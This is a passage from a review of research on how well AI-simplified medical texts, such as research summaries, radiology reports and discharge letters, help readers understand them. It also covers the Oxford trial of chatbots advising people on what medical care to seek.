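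Confidence varied by topic. Patients felt surer of their decision about psychological support after reading the AI summary than after reading Cochrane's. An additional, unplanned analysis supported the conclusion that the two kinds of summary were equivalent for comprehension but not for confidence.

### Readability scores and ratings as substitutes for a test

Testing every text on readers is slow and expensive, so developers usually rely on automated metrics. Guo and colleagues checked whether ten of these metrics predicted how well people answered comprehension questions. Only one, QAEval, was a significant predictor. It generates questions from a human-written reference text and checks whether another model can answer them from the summary. Several of the other metrics measure how many words or phrases the summary shares with the reference. A summary can score well on these while omitting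 a key result, but QAEval is likely to detect the omission.

The ten metrics did not include readability formulas, but other results from the same study suggest that these formulas are a poor guide to comprehension. GPT-4's summaries had better readability scores than the human-written ones but led to fewer correct answers. The difference in readability scores between technical abstracts and human-written plain summaries of the same studies was not statistically significant.

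In the Galway trial, the AI-assisted and human summaries had almost the same Flesch–Kincaid grade (8.20 and 8.38), but the AI-assisted ones scored much higher on the Flesch Reading Ease scale (63 versus 50), where higher is easier. The two formulas weight sentence length and word length differently. Readers understood both sets of summaries equally well.

Researchers still use readability formulas as targets. In *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (2026), a system rewrote answers to 20 questions about diabetes, retrying whenever a rewrite missed a set Flesch–Kincaid grade. All 20 answers reached the target, which was likely given the retries, and the average grade for the ten harder questions fell from 11.8 to 5.0. These grades don't show whether patients found the new answers clearer.

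Other studies rely on readers' preferences. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), people from scientific fields outside computing compared a summary of a computing paper with a version simplified by GPT-4o mini. They said which was better for understanding, naturalness and simplicity, or that they saw no difference. Their answers show which version they thought they understood better.

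A much larger study from South Korea has the same limitation. *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations* (Seo, Yook and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomized experiments with 500 people each. Digital therapeutics are software programs that treat a health condition, in this case insomnia or nicotine dependence. Participants had at least mild insomnia symptoms or smoked at least five cigarettes a day. They read either the manufacturer's explanation or a GPT-4o version written for a reading age of 10 to 11, which three psychiatrists had checked for accuracy.

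In both experiments, perceived understanding rose more among people who read the GPT-4o version. They also rated it easier and clearer, though these differences were small to moderate. The study did not test knowledge, and Seo and colleagues say objective tests are still needed. Formatting may also explain some of the differences, because the GPT-4o version had clearer paragraphs and highlighted key points, while the manufacturer's version was plain text.

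It is hard to guess from people's own reports what a test of their understanding would have found. In Guo's study, readers rated AI and human summaries about equally but learned less from the AI ones. In the experiment on drug fact boxes, people learned more from a table than from prose but did not feel better informed.

In Guo's study, readers who rated a summary more highly tended to answer more questions about it correctly. The link was strongest for ratings of faithfulness and of whether the summary added useful background. The result for background fits Google's lung passage, where the AI version explained difficult terms. But a link between individual readers' ratings and their scores doesn't mean that average ratings will show which version teaches more, and in this study they didn't.

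Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *KnowledgeGain*, propose measuring what people learn by giving them the same questions before and after reading:

Gain = score after − score before

Normalized gain = (score after − score before) ÷ (100% − score before)

Someone whose score rises from 20% to 80% gains 60 points, or 75% of what they had left to learn, while someone who rises from 60% to 80% gains 20 points, or 50%. Both would get the same score on a test given only after reading. Each question also has an "I do not know" option, which helps separate people who lack an answer from people who believe a wrong one.

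A study of 30 science and engineering undergraduates compared news articles, technical abstracts and social media posts about 30 research topics. The median learning gain was about 60 points for news articles and 50 for abstracts, but the difference was not statistically significant. Social media posts were the quickest to read but taught the students much less. Professional writers wrote the news articles, so even skilled simplification may not add much for readers with some scientific training.

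Soós and colleagues then built a simulated reader to compare many AI-written articles cheaply. A language model that simply answered the questions was far more accurate than the students and never answered "I do not know." The researchers therefore made it write a short note of what a reader might remember, answer from that note alone, and give probabilities for the options, including "I do not know." In a second study with people, participants scored higher with articles chosen by the simulated reader than with articles from a strong AI system without this selection. The questions cover only the claims in the abstract, but they give developers a target closer to learning than a school-grade reading level.

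### What a simpler sentence can lose

Readers who understand a summary will still be misinformed if it overstates the research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for overstatement in 4,900 summaries from ten models. They counted a conclusion as "generalized" if it described a whole category of people or things without saying how many of them it applied to, put a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. They checked how often the models' summaries contained such conclusions when the original texts did not.

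In one of their examples, the original abstract concluded that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, taken once a week at either of two doses, had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in this group. The table shows the differences between the two versions.

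| Original conclusion | AI summary | What readers can no longer tell |
|---|---|---|
| Better than a placebo | "Effective" | That the comparison was with no active drug |
| Over 26 weeks | No time limit | That longer-term results are unknown |
| 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week | No dose | Which doses the researchers tested |
| No effect on body mass index | Not mentioned | That the drug did not help with weight |
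| No statement about safety | "Safe" | That this claim goes beyond the conclusion |
| "Was superior" | "Is" effective | That the result comes from one past study |

Plain wording can avoid these losses. A writer could say, "In a 26-week trial, young people with type 2 diabetes who took dulaglutide once a week controlled their blood sugar better than those who took a dummy drug. Dulaglutide did not affect their body mass index." This leaves out the exact doses but keeps the main limits on the claim in words that most people know.

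Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20% contained a generalized conclusion. The table below shows the same percentage for summaries by four models, which were given first a simple request and then an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
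| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made overgeneralization worse for every model except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, much as telling someone not to think of a pink elephant brings one to mind, but they did not test this. The Claude models stayed closest to the originals, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet still produced generalized conclusions in 40% of its summaries. That was twice the rate in the abstracts, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

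Peters and Chin-Yee also had models summarize 100 full medical articles and compared the results with summaries that experts had written for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion were almost five times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts'. AI summaries might compare better with those from newspapers and university press offices, which have more reason to exaggerate than these experts did.

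Preference training could be part of the cause. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that people may rate answers that sound confident and apply widely higher than precise but complicated ones. Models would then learn to drop the qualifications. The evidence is indirect, since the study did not compare models before and after preference training.

The study's definition of a generalized conclusion is also strict. Changing "was associated" to "is associated" counts, even though a plain-language editor might make the same change and few readers would notice. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that broad statements are sometimes justified and can make science more accessible. They measured whether summaries generalized beyond their sources, not whether readers drew false conclusions from them.

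Broad statements may mislead some readers more than others. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) discusses claims such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events," which leave out how many people benefit. A doctor may take this to mean an average across large groups, while a patient may expect the pills to prevent their own heart attack.

Better instructions may reduce the problem. In the Copenhagen study, the two Cochrane editors judged that ChatGPT-4o described the limits of the evidence well enough in 64% of their assessments, compared with 36% for the human authors. The researchers had written a long prompt based on Cochrane's guidance after earlier prompts led ChatGPT to omit content or change its meaning. Telling a model exactly what to include may work better than telling it to be accurate, but neither study compared the two approaches.

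Peters and Chin-Yee found that lowering a model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its wording is, might also help. At the lowest temperature, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower than at a typical temperature. Most users of a chatbot's ordinary website or app can't change this setting.

### Why the trials disagree

Most of the apparent conflict between studies comes from differences in what researchers compared the AI text with, whether people corrected the text first, and whether researchers tested the readers.

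| Study | AI text | Comparator | Comprehension with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidroz and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Flash, unedited | Original expert text | 3.9 points higher |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-4, unedited | Human plain language summary | Lower |
| Devane and colleagues | ChatGPT, corrected by experts | Published Cochrane summary | About the same |
| Trial in Split | ChatGPT-4o | Published Cochrane summary | No clear difference |
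| Ágústsdóttir and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o, unedited | Published Cochrane summary | Not tested |
| Seo and colleagues | GPT-4o, checked by psychiatrists | Manufacturer's text | Not tested |

The results from Google and from Guo's team are compatible, because an AI rewrite can be easier to understand than a technical paper and still be worse than a good human summary. Google's comparison is the relevant one for someone reading a paper that has no plain summary, while a journal that already pays people to write summaries should give more weight to Guo's.

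It is harder to explain why AI summaries did worse than human ones in Guo's study but not in the Galway trial. Experts corrected the Galway summaries, and the AI system worked from the whole review rather than just an abstract. The Galway questions also followed Cochrane's standard template for summaries, so both versions probably covered the answers. Average scores were near 89%, so the test may have been too easy to reveal a small difference. Any of these could be the reason, and so could the choice of texts, since Guo's team used 50 studies and the Galway team used only three reviews.

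The studies also used different models, and all those named in the table date from 2023 or 2024. Even some studies published in the second half of 2026 used GPT-4o or its smaller version, so their results may not apply to the models people use now. More capable models may make fewer factual mistakes, but their summaries aren't necessarily better. Most of the newer models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested in March 2025 overgeneralized more than the older ones.

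Repeating Guo's experiment with a current model would be fairly cheap, because the 50 abstracts, the human summaries and the questions already exist. Researchers could also give the same questions to people who read only the technical abstract. None of the trials in the table tested an original text, an AI rewrite and a human rewrite together, so they can't show how much of a good human summary's benefit an AI version provides.

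## Radiology reports and discharge letters rewritten for patients

Unlike a summary of published research, which concerns people in general, a scan report or hospital letter is about the patient reading it. Most of these documents are written at least partly for another doctor. A radiologist, the doctor who interprets scans, writes a report for the doctor who requested the scan. A hospital doctor writes a discharge letter partly to tell the patient's usual doctor what happened and what to do next.

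Patients increasingly read their own radiology reports and discharge letters, partly because of changes in the law. Alabed, Anderson and colleagues (2026) note in *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* that the 21st Century Cures Act requires immediate release of medical records to patients in the United States. People in the UK and the European Union have a legal right to see their records, and UK patients can open scan reports on the NHS App. A patient may therefore read a result, even one reporting a fetal death, before any doctor has explained it.

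Knowing that patients will read a report can also change what radiologists write. Alabed and colleagues describe concerns that a radiologist might leave out a minor finding to avoid questions, or hint at cancer by recommending a specialist meeting without naming the disease. A separate version for patients could let the original stay blunt and technical, provided the rewrite keeps the original's meaning.

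### What a rewrite can lose

A radiologist might write, "New 7 mm indeterminate right upper lobe nodule, cannot exclude malignancy; recommend repeat CT in 3 months." A language model might rewrite this as "The scan found a small spot in your right lung that doesn't look like cancer, and your doctor may suggest another scan."

| Original | Rewrite | What the patient can no longer tell |
|---|---|---|
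| "New" | Not mentioned | That the spot was not on an earlier scan |
| "7 mm" | "Small" | The size, which helps doctors decide on follow-up |
| "Indeterminate", "cannot exclude malignancy" | "Doesn't look like cancer" | That it could be cancer |
| "Recommend repeat CT in 3 months" | "May suggest another scan" | That the radiologist wants a scan, and by when |

All four changes make the finding seem less serious. A rewrite can also be too alarming. "You may have lung cancer" doesn't contradict the original, but many patients would take it to mean that cancer is likely, when the radiologist meant only that this scan couldn't rule it out.

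A better version is almost as simple: "The scan shows a 7 mm spot in the upper part of your right lung that wasn't on your last scan. This scan can't show whether it is harmless or cancer. The radiologist recommends another CT scan in three months to see whether it has changed." The radiologist had not given a reason for the follow-up scan, so someone would need to check that the last six words are right.

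Naidu, Muthyala and colleagues (2026) warn in *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication* that an AI rewrite that mishandles the phrase "cannot exclude malignancy" may reverse a report's message. They cite studies of bone and joint scans in which about 2–7% of AI rewrites contained invented details or distorted caveats.

The most readable explanation may also be the least cautious. *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Models in Explaining Radiology Reports* (Bozer and Pekçevik, 2025) compared explanations of 100 reports by the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. ChatGPT's explanations had the best readability scores but averaged only 0.88 out of 2 for acknowledging uncertainty, while Copilot's were the hardest to read and averaged 1.62. A hospital choosing among the three by readability score would have picked the one that acknowledged uncertainty least, though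 three chatbots are too few to show that readability and caution generally conflict.

### Ratings of 12,922 simplified reports

Alabed and colleagues combined 38 studies, published from 2022 to 2025, in which AI systems simplified scan reports. All but three used OpenAI's GPT models. Across the studies, 387 lay people and 121 clinicians judged 12,922 simplified reports.

| Measure | Original reports | AI versions |
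|---|---|---|
| Lay readers' perceived understanding, out of 5 | 2.16 | 4.04 |
| Flesch–Kincaid grade, CT | 13.4 | 7.3 |
| Flesch–Kincaid grade, X-ray | 12.4 | 7.3 |
| Flesch–Kincaid grade, MRI | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| Clinicians' rating for accuracy, out of 5 | – | 4.45 |
| Clinicians' rating for completeness, out of 5 | – | 4.53 |
| Clinicians' rating for suitability to release, out of 5 | – | 3.93 |
| Clinicians' agreement that there was no potential for harm, out of 5 | – | 3.79 |

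In the ten studies where the same people rated both versions, the AI version scored 2.00 points higher on a scale of 1 to 5 (95% confidence interval 1.54 to 2.46). Alabed and colleagues also report this gain as an 87% improvement, but that percentage depends on how the scale is numbered. On a scale of 0 to 4, the same answers would have given an improvement of 162%.

The drop of five or six school grades is also uncertain, because scan reports are full of abbreviations, numbers and odd punctuation, which make it hard for software to tell where a sentence ends. The AI versions were often longer than the originals because the models added definitions and comparisons.

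None of the pooled results comes from a comprehension test, a limit that Alabed and colleagues acknowledge. Naidu and colleagues reviewed 28 studies of report simplification and counted only one that tested comprehension directly, *The Impact of Large Language Model-Generated Radiology Report Summaries on Patient Comprehension* by Berigan, Short and colleagues. Even that study may not have done so. According to AuntMinnie's *Large language models help patients understand radiology reports*, the 99 patients in this randomized trial answered surveys about how well they understood. Those who received a patient-friendly report from the company Scanslated, with or without a summary by Gemini, reported understanding more than those who received only the standard report. One of the trial's authors was affiliated with Scanslated.

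In 13 of the studies that Alabed and colleagues reviewed, which gave an overall error rate, about 7.2% of the AI versions had wrong, missing or invented information. Based on only two studies, 0.9% of reports (38 of 4,037) had clinically significant errors, which might change the apparent diagnosis or its severity.

Clinicians rated GPT-4's versions more accurate than the older GPT-3.5's (4.77 versus 4.09). Most of the review's data come from systems that their makers have since replaced.

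### When readers don't know that AI was involved

In *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification*, Horr, Walther and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial that concealed the use of AI, because people may judge a text differently if they know that AI wrote it. They approached 189 people in a German hospital's radiology waiting area, and 100 agreed to take part. Half read a conventional report on a fictitious brain scan, and half read GPT-4o's simplified version, which two radiologists had reviewed. The scan showed an apparent meningioma, a usually benign tumor of the membranes around the brain, along with several incidental findings.

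Readers rated the simplified report an average of 4.21 out of 5 for overall impression and the conventional one 2.05. The simplified report also scored higher on clarity and structure (4.00 against 2.17), usability (4.05 against 2.49), and tone and trust (4.03 against 2.83). But in the only study in the review by Alabed and colleagues that measured patients' trust, 32 patients trusted the radiologists' reports slightly more than the AI versions.

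Horr and colleagues did not test comprehension. This matters because one question in their score for tone and trust counted feeling less uncertain after reading as an improvement. That makes sense if the uncertainty comes from jargon, but a patient with an indeterminate lung nodule ought to feel uncertain about it, and a rewrite that removed that feeling would mislead them.

A larger trial did include a quiz and found a much smaller benefit. In *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, Alarifi, Almanaa and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 803 online workers to read either a real, anonymized brain scan report or a version simplified by ChatGPT 5.2. Average quiz scores were 5.61 out of 7 for the original and 5.78 for the simplified version, a difference of about two percentage points.

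Readers of the original report already got 80% of the questions right, which left limited room for improvement. This may be partly because more than 80% of participants reported having a degree, although 73% scored below "adequate" on a standard health literacy test. Participants were paid 25 cents, so some may not have read carefully.

### Discharge letters and notes

Studies of discharge documents have used comprehension tests more often, and most of the gains are larger. For *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, Bert, Rosset and colleagues (2026) wrote a fictional Italian letter for a patient with chronic lung disease. They had GPT-4 rewrite it in simpler language with clearer organization, and did not edit the result. Their first study recruited adults through social media, and their second recruited medical and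 nursing students in Turin.

These were quasi-experiments because the researchers assigned people to groups by whether their age was odd or even, not at random. This is unlikely to affect how well someone understands a letter, so the groups were probably similar. The first study's AI group did include more people with healthcare experience, but the researchers adjusted for this in their analysis.

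Members of the general public had a median score of 2 out of 5 with the original letter and 4 with the AI version. Students took a six-point test on a longer letter, and their median was 3 with the original and 4 with the AI version. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the gains were 1.4 points for the general public and 0.9 for students.

| Information tested | General public | Students |
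|---|---|---|
| Date of the follow-up appointment | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| All other items, on diagnosis, treatment, investigations and follow-up | AI letter better | AI letter better |

Bert and colleagues attribute the exception to a ceiling effect. Both letters gave the appointment date clearly, so most readers could presumably find it in either, and simplifying the letter could help little. The same reasoning suggests that rewriting is more worthwhile for disease names and the purposes of drugs, which often need explaining, than for dates.

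People without healthcare experience gained the most. Their median score was 1 with the original letter and 3.5 with the AI version, slightly above the 3 that people with healthcare experience scored on the original.

The AI letters achieved this with almost no change in readability score. On the Gulpease index, an Italian formula in which a higher score means easier text, the first letter went from 49.9 to 48.6 and the second from 48.7 to 49.1. Like Flesch–Kincaid, Gulpease doesn't measure organization or explanation, which may be what improved in the AI letters.

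Two problems could have inflated the first study's result. About a quarter of the participants in each group dropped out before finishing the test, and the people who marked the open-ended answers knew which letter each participant had read. The markers in the second study knew this too.

Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Cross-Sectional Study of GPT4-Based Plain Language Translation of Clinical Notes*, recruited patients through the online portal of Duke University's health system in North Carolina and tested how well they understood clinical notes that were not their own. The notes described hospital stays for pneumonia, heart failure, stroke or a dangerous complication of diabetes. Each patient read two notes in their original form and two in GPT-4's plain-language version. After each note, they answered multiple-choice questions about why the person was in hospital, what happened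 there, which medicines the person should take and why a follow-up visit was needed.

The 553 patients who finished averaged 1.9 correct answers out of 4 with the original notes and 3.1 with the translations. They read the translations in about half the time, 158 seconds instead of 324. Their confidence also rose, from 4.3 to 6.3 on an 8-point scale. As in Google's trial, the averages don't show whether patients became overconfident.

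Kumar and colleagues asked patients how much they knew about health and medicine, how confident they were in understanding health information, and whether they could fill in medical forms alone. Patients who rated their health knowledge lower gained more from the translations. In a preliminary analysis, Black patients scored 0.63 points below white patients on the original notes but only 0.22 points below on the translations, after the researchers adjusted for other factors related to health literacy.

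This narrowing may come partly from the test, which had only four questions, so patients who did well on the original notes could not improve by much. The study may also have missed many of the people it was most meant to help. According to 2 Minute Medicine, 1,039 people enrolled, and those who didn't finish were disproportionately Black or without a bachelor's degree.

A smaller study, *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients' Medical Comprehension* (Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues, 2026), shows what patients still missed. The participants were 48 people in Germany trained to play patients. Each read a discharge letter and GPT-4's version of it, in random order, and answered open questions in their own words with the text in view. Doctors had listed 24 things a patient should learn from each of three letters.

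| Information | Fully reported with original | Fully reported with AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Medication | 50.8% | 66.9% |
| Appointments and other follow-up tasks | 39.2% | 49.4% |
| Lifestyle and managing the disease | 39.7% | 42.6% |
| All items, including prevention of complications | 38.5% | 45.7% |

The original letter listed drugs in a condensed table, while the AI version explained what each drug was for. Tables helped readers in the earlier experiment on drug fact boxes, but those tables included the explanations readers needed.

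Even with the AI version, participants failed to mention 24% of the items. They did worst on preventing complications, where they missed 37%. Simpler words make each fact easier to find, but they don't necessarily help a patient connect a symptom such as shaking with low blood sugar and know what to do about it.

GPT-4 also left out five of the 72 items. Holderried and colleagues excluded these items from the main comparison for both versions. The exclusion favored the AI letters, but the team reports that including the items did not change the overall pattern.

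All these comparisons set the AI text against a document written for clinicians. An earlier survey, *Patient-Representing Population's Perceptions of GPT-Generated Versus Standard Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, compared GPT's instructions with an emergency department's standard ones, which are closer to what patients normally receive. Readers weren't told which was which. For information on the diagnosis, 89% found GPT's version easy to understand and 88% the standard one. Gaps on other topics were wider, but none was statistically significant. As with research summaries, AI may help less when the existing text was already written for patients.

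### Medicines, appointments and alarm

A better letter benefits patients if it helps them take the right medicines, keep their appointments, recognize danger signs and avoid needless worry. None of the trials described here measured whether patients took their medicines correctly or attended follow-up visits. Bert and colleagues say they did not assess medication errors, self-management or readmissions, and Kumar and colleagues leave health outcomes for future research.

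Bert and colleagues cite earlier research that linked more readable discharge documents to fewer questions from patients and less unplanned care, which gives some reason to expect an effect. But that research did not involve AI rewrites, and a better test score needn't lead to better attendance. Patients may know when their appointment is and still miss it because they have no transport.

Researchers have measured anxiety mostly in people reading about someone else's scan. In the trial by Alarifi and colleagues, simplified reports raised understanding a little, and average anxiety was almost identical with the original and simplified versions (3.23 and 3.24). People who scored higher on the quiz were slightly more anxious, which the researchers call a "paradox of clarity," but the randomized comparison gives little support to the idea that simplifying a report causes anxiety.

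RSNA's *Using AI Could Help Patients Understand Radiology Reports* describes an online survey of 1,815 people about lung screening results, in which simplified reports did reduce anxiety. After reading the AI version, people were also more willing to wait for a scheduled appointment instead of calling the doctor that day. However, everyone read the original first, so some of the change could come from seeing the same result a second time. *AI summaries clarify lung screening results*, another account of the study, lists urgency, next steps, risk and prognosis as the main needs the summaries left unresolved.

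Fewer calls to the doctor would not always be a benefit. If 100 patients have harmless findings and ten have findings that need prompt attention, a good rewrite should reduce calls from the 100 but not from the ten. If a trial counted only total calls, researchers could count it as a success when falsely reassured patients didn't call.

### Clinician review or direct release

Hospitals that use AI rewrites must decide whether a clinician should approve each one before the patient sees it. The argument for review is that even rare errors can do harm. If 0.9% of rewritten reports contained a clinically significant error, a hospital releasing 100,000 a year would send out about 900 with such an error.

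Other studies found more frequent problems, though not all would be dangerous. In a trial of 200 cancer patients in Munich, radiologists found factual errors in 6% of the AI versions, omissions in 7% and inappropriate additions in 3%, according to The ASCO Post's *AI Simplifies Patients' Comprehension of CT Reports* (2025). Some of the errors and omissions were severe. Patients rated the simplified reports as far easier to understand and read them in a median of two minutes instead of seven, but a patient who finds a report clear is unlikely to notice that a finding is missing.

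Rewritten discharge notes have similar problems. At NYU Langone Health in New York, GPT-4 rewrote 50 notes, lowering them from an 11th-grade to a sixth-grade reading level. But physicians gave the top accuracy rating in only 54% of their assessments and judged the text entirely complete in 56%, as Becker's Hospital Review's *AI makes physicians' notes more patient friendly* reports.

One argument for releasing AI summaries directly to patients is that clinician review delays them. In the trial by Berigan and colleagues, clinicians substantially edited 80% of the summaries, and patients waited a median of roughly three to four days for them, according to Naidu and colleagues. During that wait, patients who can already open the original report would be left with the text they find hardest to understand. In Kumar's study, patients answered fewer than half the questions correctly after reading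 the original notes. Alabed and colleagues add that the extra work might make review impractical in most radiology departments.

Patients can also paste a report into a chatbot, with no clinician checking the answer. Bozer and Pekçevik found that explanations from the three free chatbots averaged 1.97 out of 2 for medical correctness. Supporters of direct release can cite this as evidence that most unreviewed explanations are sound. Supporters of review can reply that a hospital's own version carries the hospital's authority. The Munich researchers advise patients not to use a chatbot for this without a physician's help.

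The two sides' figures measure different things. The editors in Berigan's trial removed speculative or overconfident statements, many of which another study might not count as errors. Naidu and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of AI texts in observational studies needed professional revision. The share that needs editing therefore depends heavily on how strict the reviewers are.

A fair comparison would test what patients believe after reading the original, an unreviewed rewrite or a reviewed one. An unreviewed rewrite could cause fewer misunderstandings overall than the original and still cause more dangerous ones. A patient who doesn't understand "indeterminate nodule" has a reason to ask about it, which a rewrite saying "doesn't look like cancer" would remove.

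Hospitals could limit review to the reports where an error would matter most, such as those that mention possible cancer or recommend urgent follow-up. They could release the other rewrites immediately, alongside the original reports, since patients in several design studies wanted to see both. This would first require testing how reliably software can sort the reports. A model that omits "cannot exclude malignancy" from its rewrite might also fail to flag that report for review.

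## Chatbots and the decision to seek medical care

Someone who asks a chatbot whether to see a doctor about a new symptom must supply the facts themselves, often without knowing which ones matter, whereas a language model rewriting a scan report works from facts a radiologist has already supplied. If the person leaves out something important, the chatbot's reply may be easy to read and reasonable for the question asked, but wrong for that person.

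In a randomized trial led from the University of Oxford, people who used a chatbot to decide what medical care to seek chose the right level of care no more often than people who looked things up in their usual way. Bean, Payne and colleagues published the trial in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 as "Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public".

### How the Oxford trial worked

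Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone at home develops symptoms. The causes ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a potentially fatal bleed around the brain. Each scenario also described the person's daily life and medical history, so participants had to work out which details mattered. The doctors revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

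Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults online and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it replies. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went directly to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site.

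Each participant completed up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. Participants first chose the service the person in the scenario needed from five options: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. They then named every medical condition they considered relevant. This second answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition on the doctors' list, even if it also included wrong ones.

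### Where correct suggestions disappeared

The researchers also gave each model the full text of every scenario and asked it the same two questions directly. They could then compare each model's own answers with what came up in the conversations and with people's final answers.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
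| Model mentioned a relevant condition in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer included a relevant condition | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chose the right level of care | Below 44.2% | Below 44.2% | Below 44.2% |

On average, the three models named a relevant condition in 95 of every 100 answers when given the full scenario, and in 69 of every 100 conversations with users. Users named one in no more than 34 of every 100 final answers. This means that in about 26 of every 100 cases, the model could name a relevant condition from the full scenario but didn't mention it to the user. In at least another 34, the model mentioned one but the user left it out of the final answer. These figures are approximate because some users may have named a condition they already knew about.

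Part of the drop in accuracy between what the models suggested and what users listed comes from how the researchers scored the answers. An answer counted as correct if any condition listed was a match, so users who listed fewer conditions than the model mentioned had fewer chances to be right. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, while users listed 1.33.

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of chatbot users of naming a relevant condition (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have done so. They were also more likely to name a condition from the doctors' list of serious possibilities.

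This advantage did not extend to the choice of care. Across all groups, people chose the right level 43.0% of the time, and no chatbot group differed significantly from the control group. That is better than the 20% expected from guessing among five options, but every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. Naming a condition and choosing care are partly separate tasks, since someone can know that a sudden, severe headache needs a hospital without having heard of a subarachnoid hemorrhage.

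On their own, the models chose the right care an average of 56.3% of the time, so people who copied their choices would often have been wrong. Better communication could have improved people's choices somewhat, but the models also needed to judge urgency more accurately.

Participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes, even though they had done worse at naming conditions and no better at choosing care. They were about as confident in their choices as the control group.

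### What went wrong in the conversations

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of these users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the chatbot, but the other nine did not. One person whose scenario described gallstones never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

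The models made mistakes too. In two conversations, a model began with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones after the user gave more detail. In two others, the model responded mainly to a minor term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia." One model gave a UK participant part of a US phone number and then recommended calling Australia's emergency line.

Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes two people who were given the same subarachnoid hemorrhage scenario and got opposite advice from GPT-4o. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever," and GPT-4o told them to get immediate medical help. The other wrote of a "terrible headache," and GPT-4o suggested that it might be a migraine and that they should rest in a dark, quiet room.

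The two messages differed in a medically important way, although Bean and colleagues present this as a case of very similar messages getting opposite advice. Only one person mentioned that the headache started suddenly, which is a classic warning sign of this kind of bleed. A doctor would have asked how the headache began. GPT-4o's advice to the other person was unsafe even without that detail, since a severe headache with a stiff neck can also mean meningitis.

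When a model suggested the right condition, users often couldn't pick it out. Only 34.0% of the conditions that models mentioned were correct, compared with 38.7% of those in users' final answers, so users did only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. Two users seemed to treat the chatbot like a person when deciding whether to believe it, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident."

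Some users overcame the chatbot's errors. In a scenario about kidney stone pain, Llama 3 at first misinterpreted the symptoms, but the user corrected it and reached the right conclusion. Thirty conversations are too few to show how common any of these patterns is.

Developers usually test for such problems with exam questions or simulated patients, but neither method would have revealed them here. On 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% where people using them scored below 20%. When the researchers had a language model play the patient, it named a relevant condition far more often than real people (in 60.7% of cases) and did poorly on different scenarios than people did. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2026), Adam Mahdi, one of the trial's leaders, compared AI systems to new medicines, which need clinical trials before the public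 uses them.

### No group received simpler answers

The Oxford trial did not test readability. The researchers did not ask any model to write more simply or briefly for one group than for another, and the three models differed in many ways besides style. The results show that fluent answers were not enough to help people choose care, but not that simple wording did harm or that longer, more technical answers would have worked better.

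A clearer reply can help a user notice a correct suggestion, but it can't supply one that the model never made. If every user had adopted every correct suggestion, about 69% would have named a relevant condition, roughly twice as many as did. To get closer to 95%, the models would have had to obtain the missing details. Shortening a reply to a single suggestion could also backfire, because about two-thirds of the suggestions were wrong.

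Making the next step obvious is one kind of clarity that might help users. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models advise patients on what care they need, gives the example of a reply to someone who feels dizzy. The reply combines emergency warnings with a long list of possible causes, from low blood sugar to anxiety, and asks for more information only at the end. According to *CARE-Bench*, the user's only useful next step was to answer those questions, and someone who was dizzy might struggle to find them.

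A trial could test this directly by giving everyone the same model and randomizing only the layout of its final message. Half the users would see the recommended level of care first, and the other half would see it after the possible causes.

### Objections to the Oxford trial

Much more capable models have replaced the three in the trial. Bean and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their results as a lower bound on performance, though they doubt that higher exam scores will necessarily help users. The trial supports that doubt for naming conditions, which the models already did successfully 95% of the time when given all the facts. Newer models have more room to improve at judging urgency and asking for missing details. However, one of the trial's researchers writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer systems still find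 similar problems.

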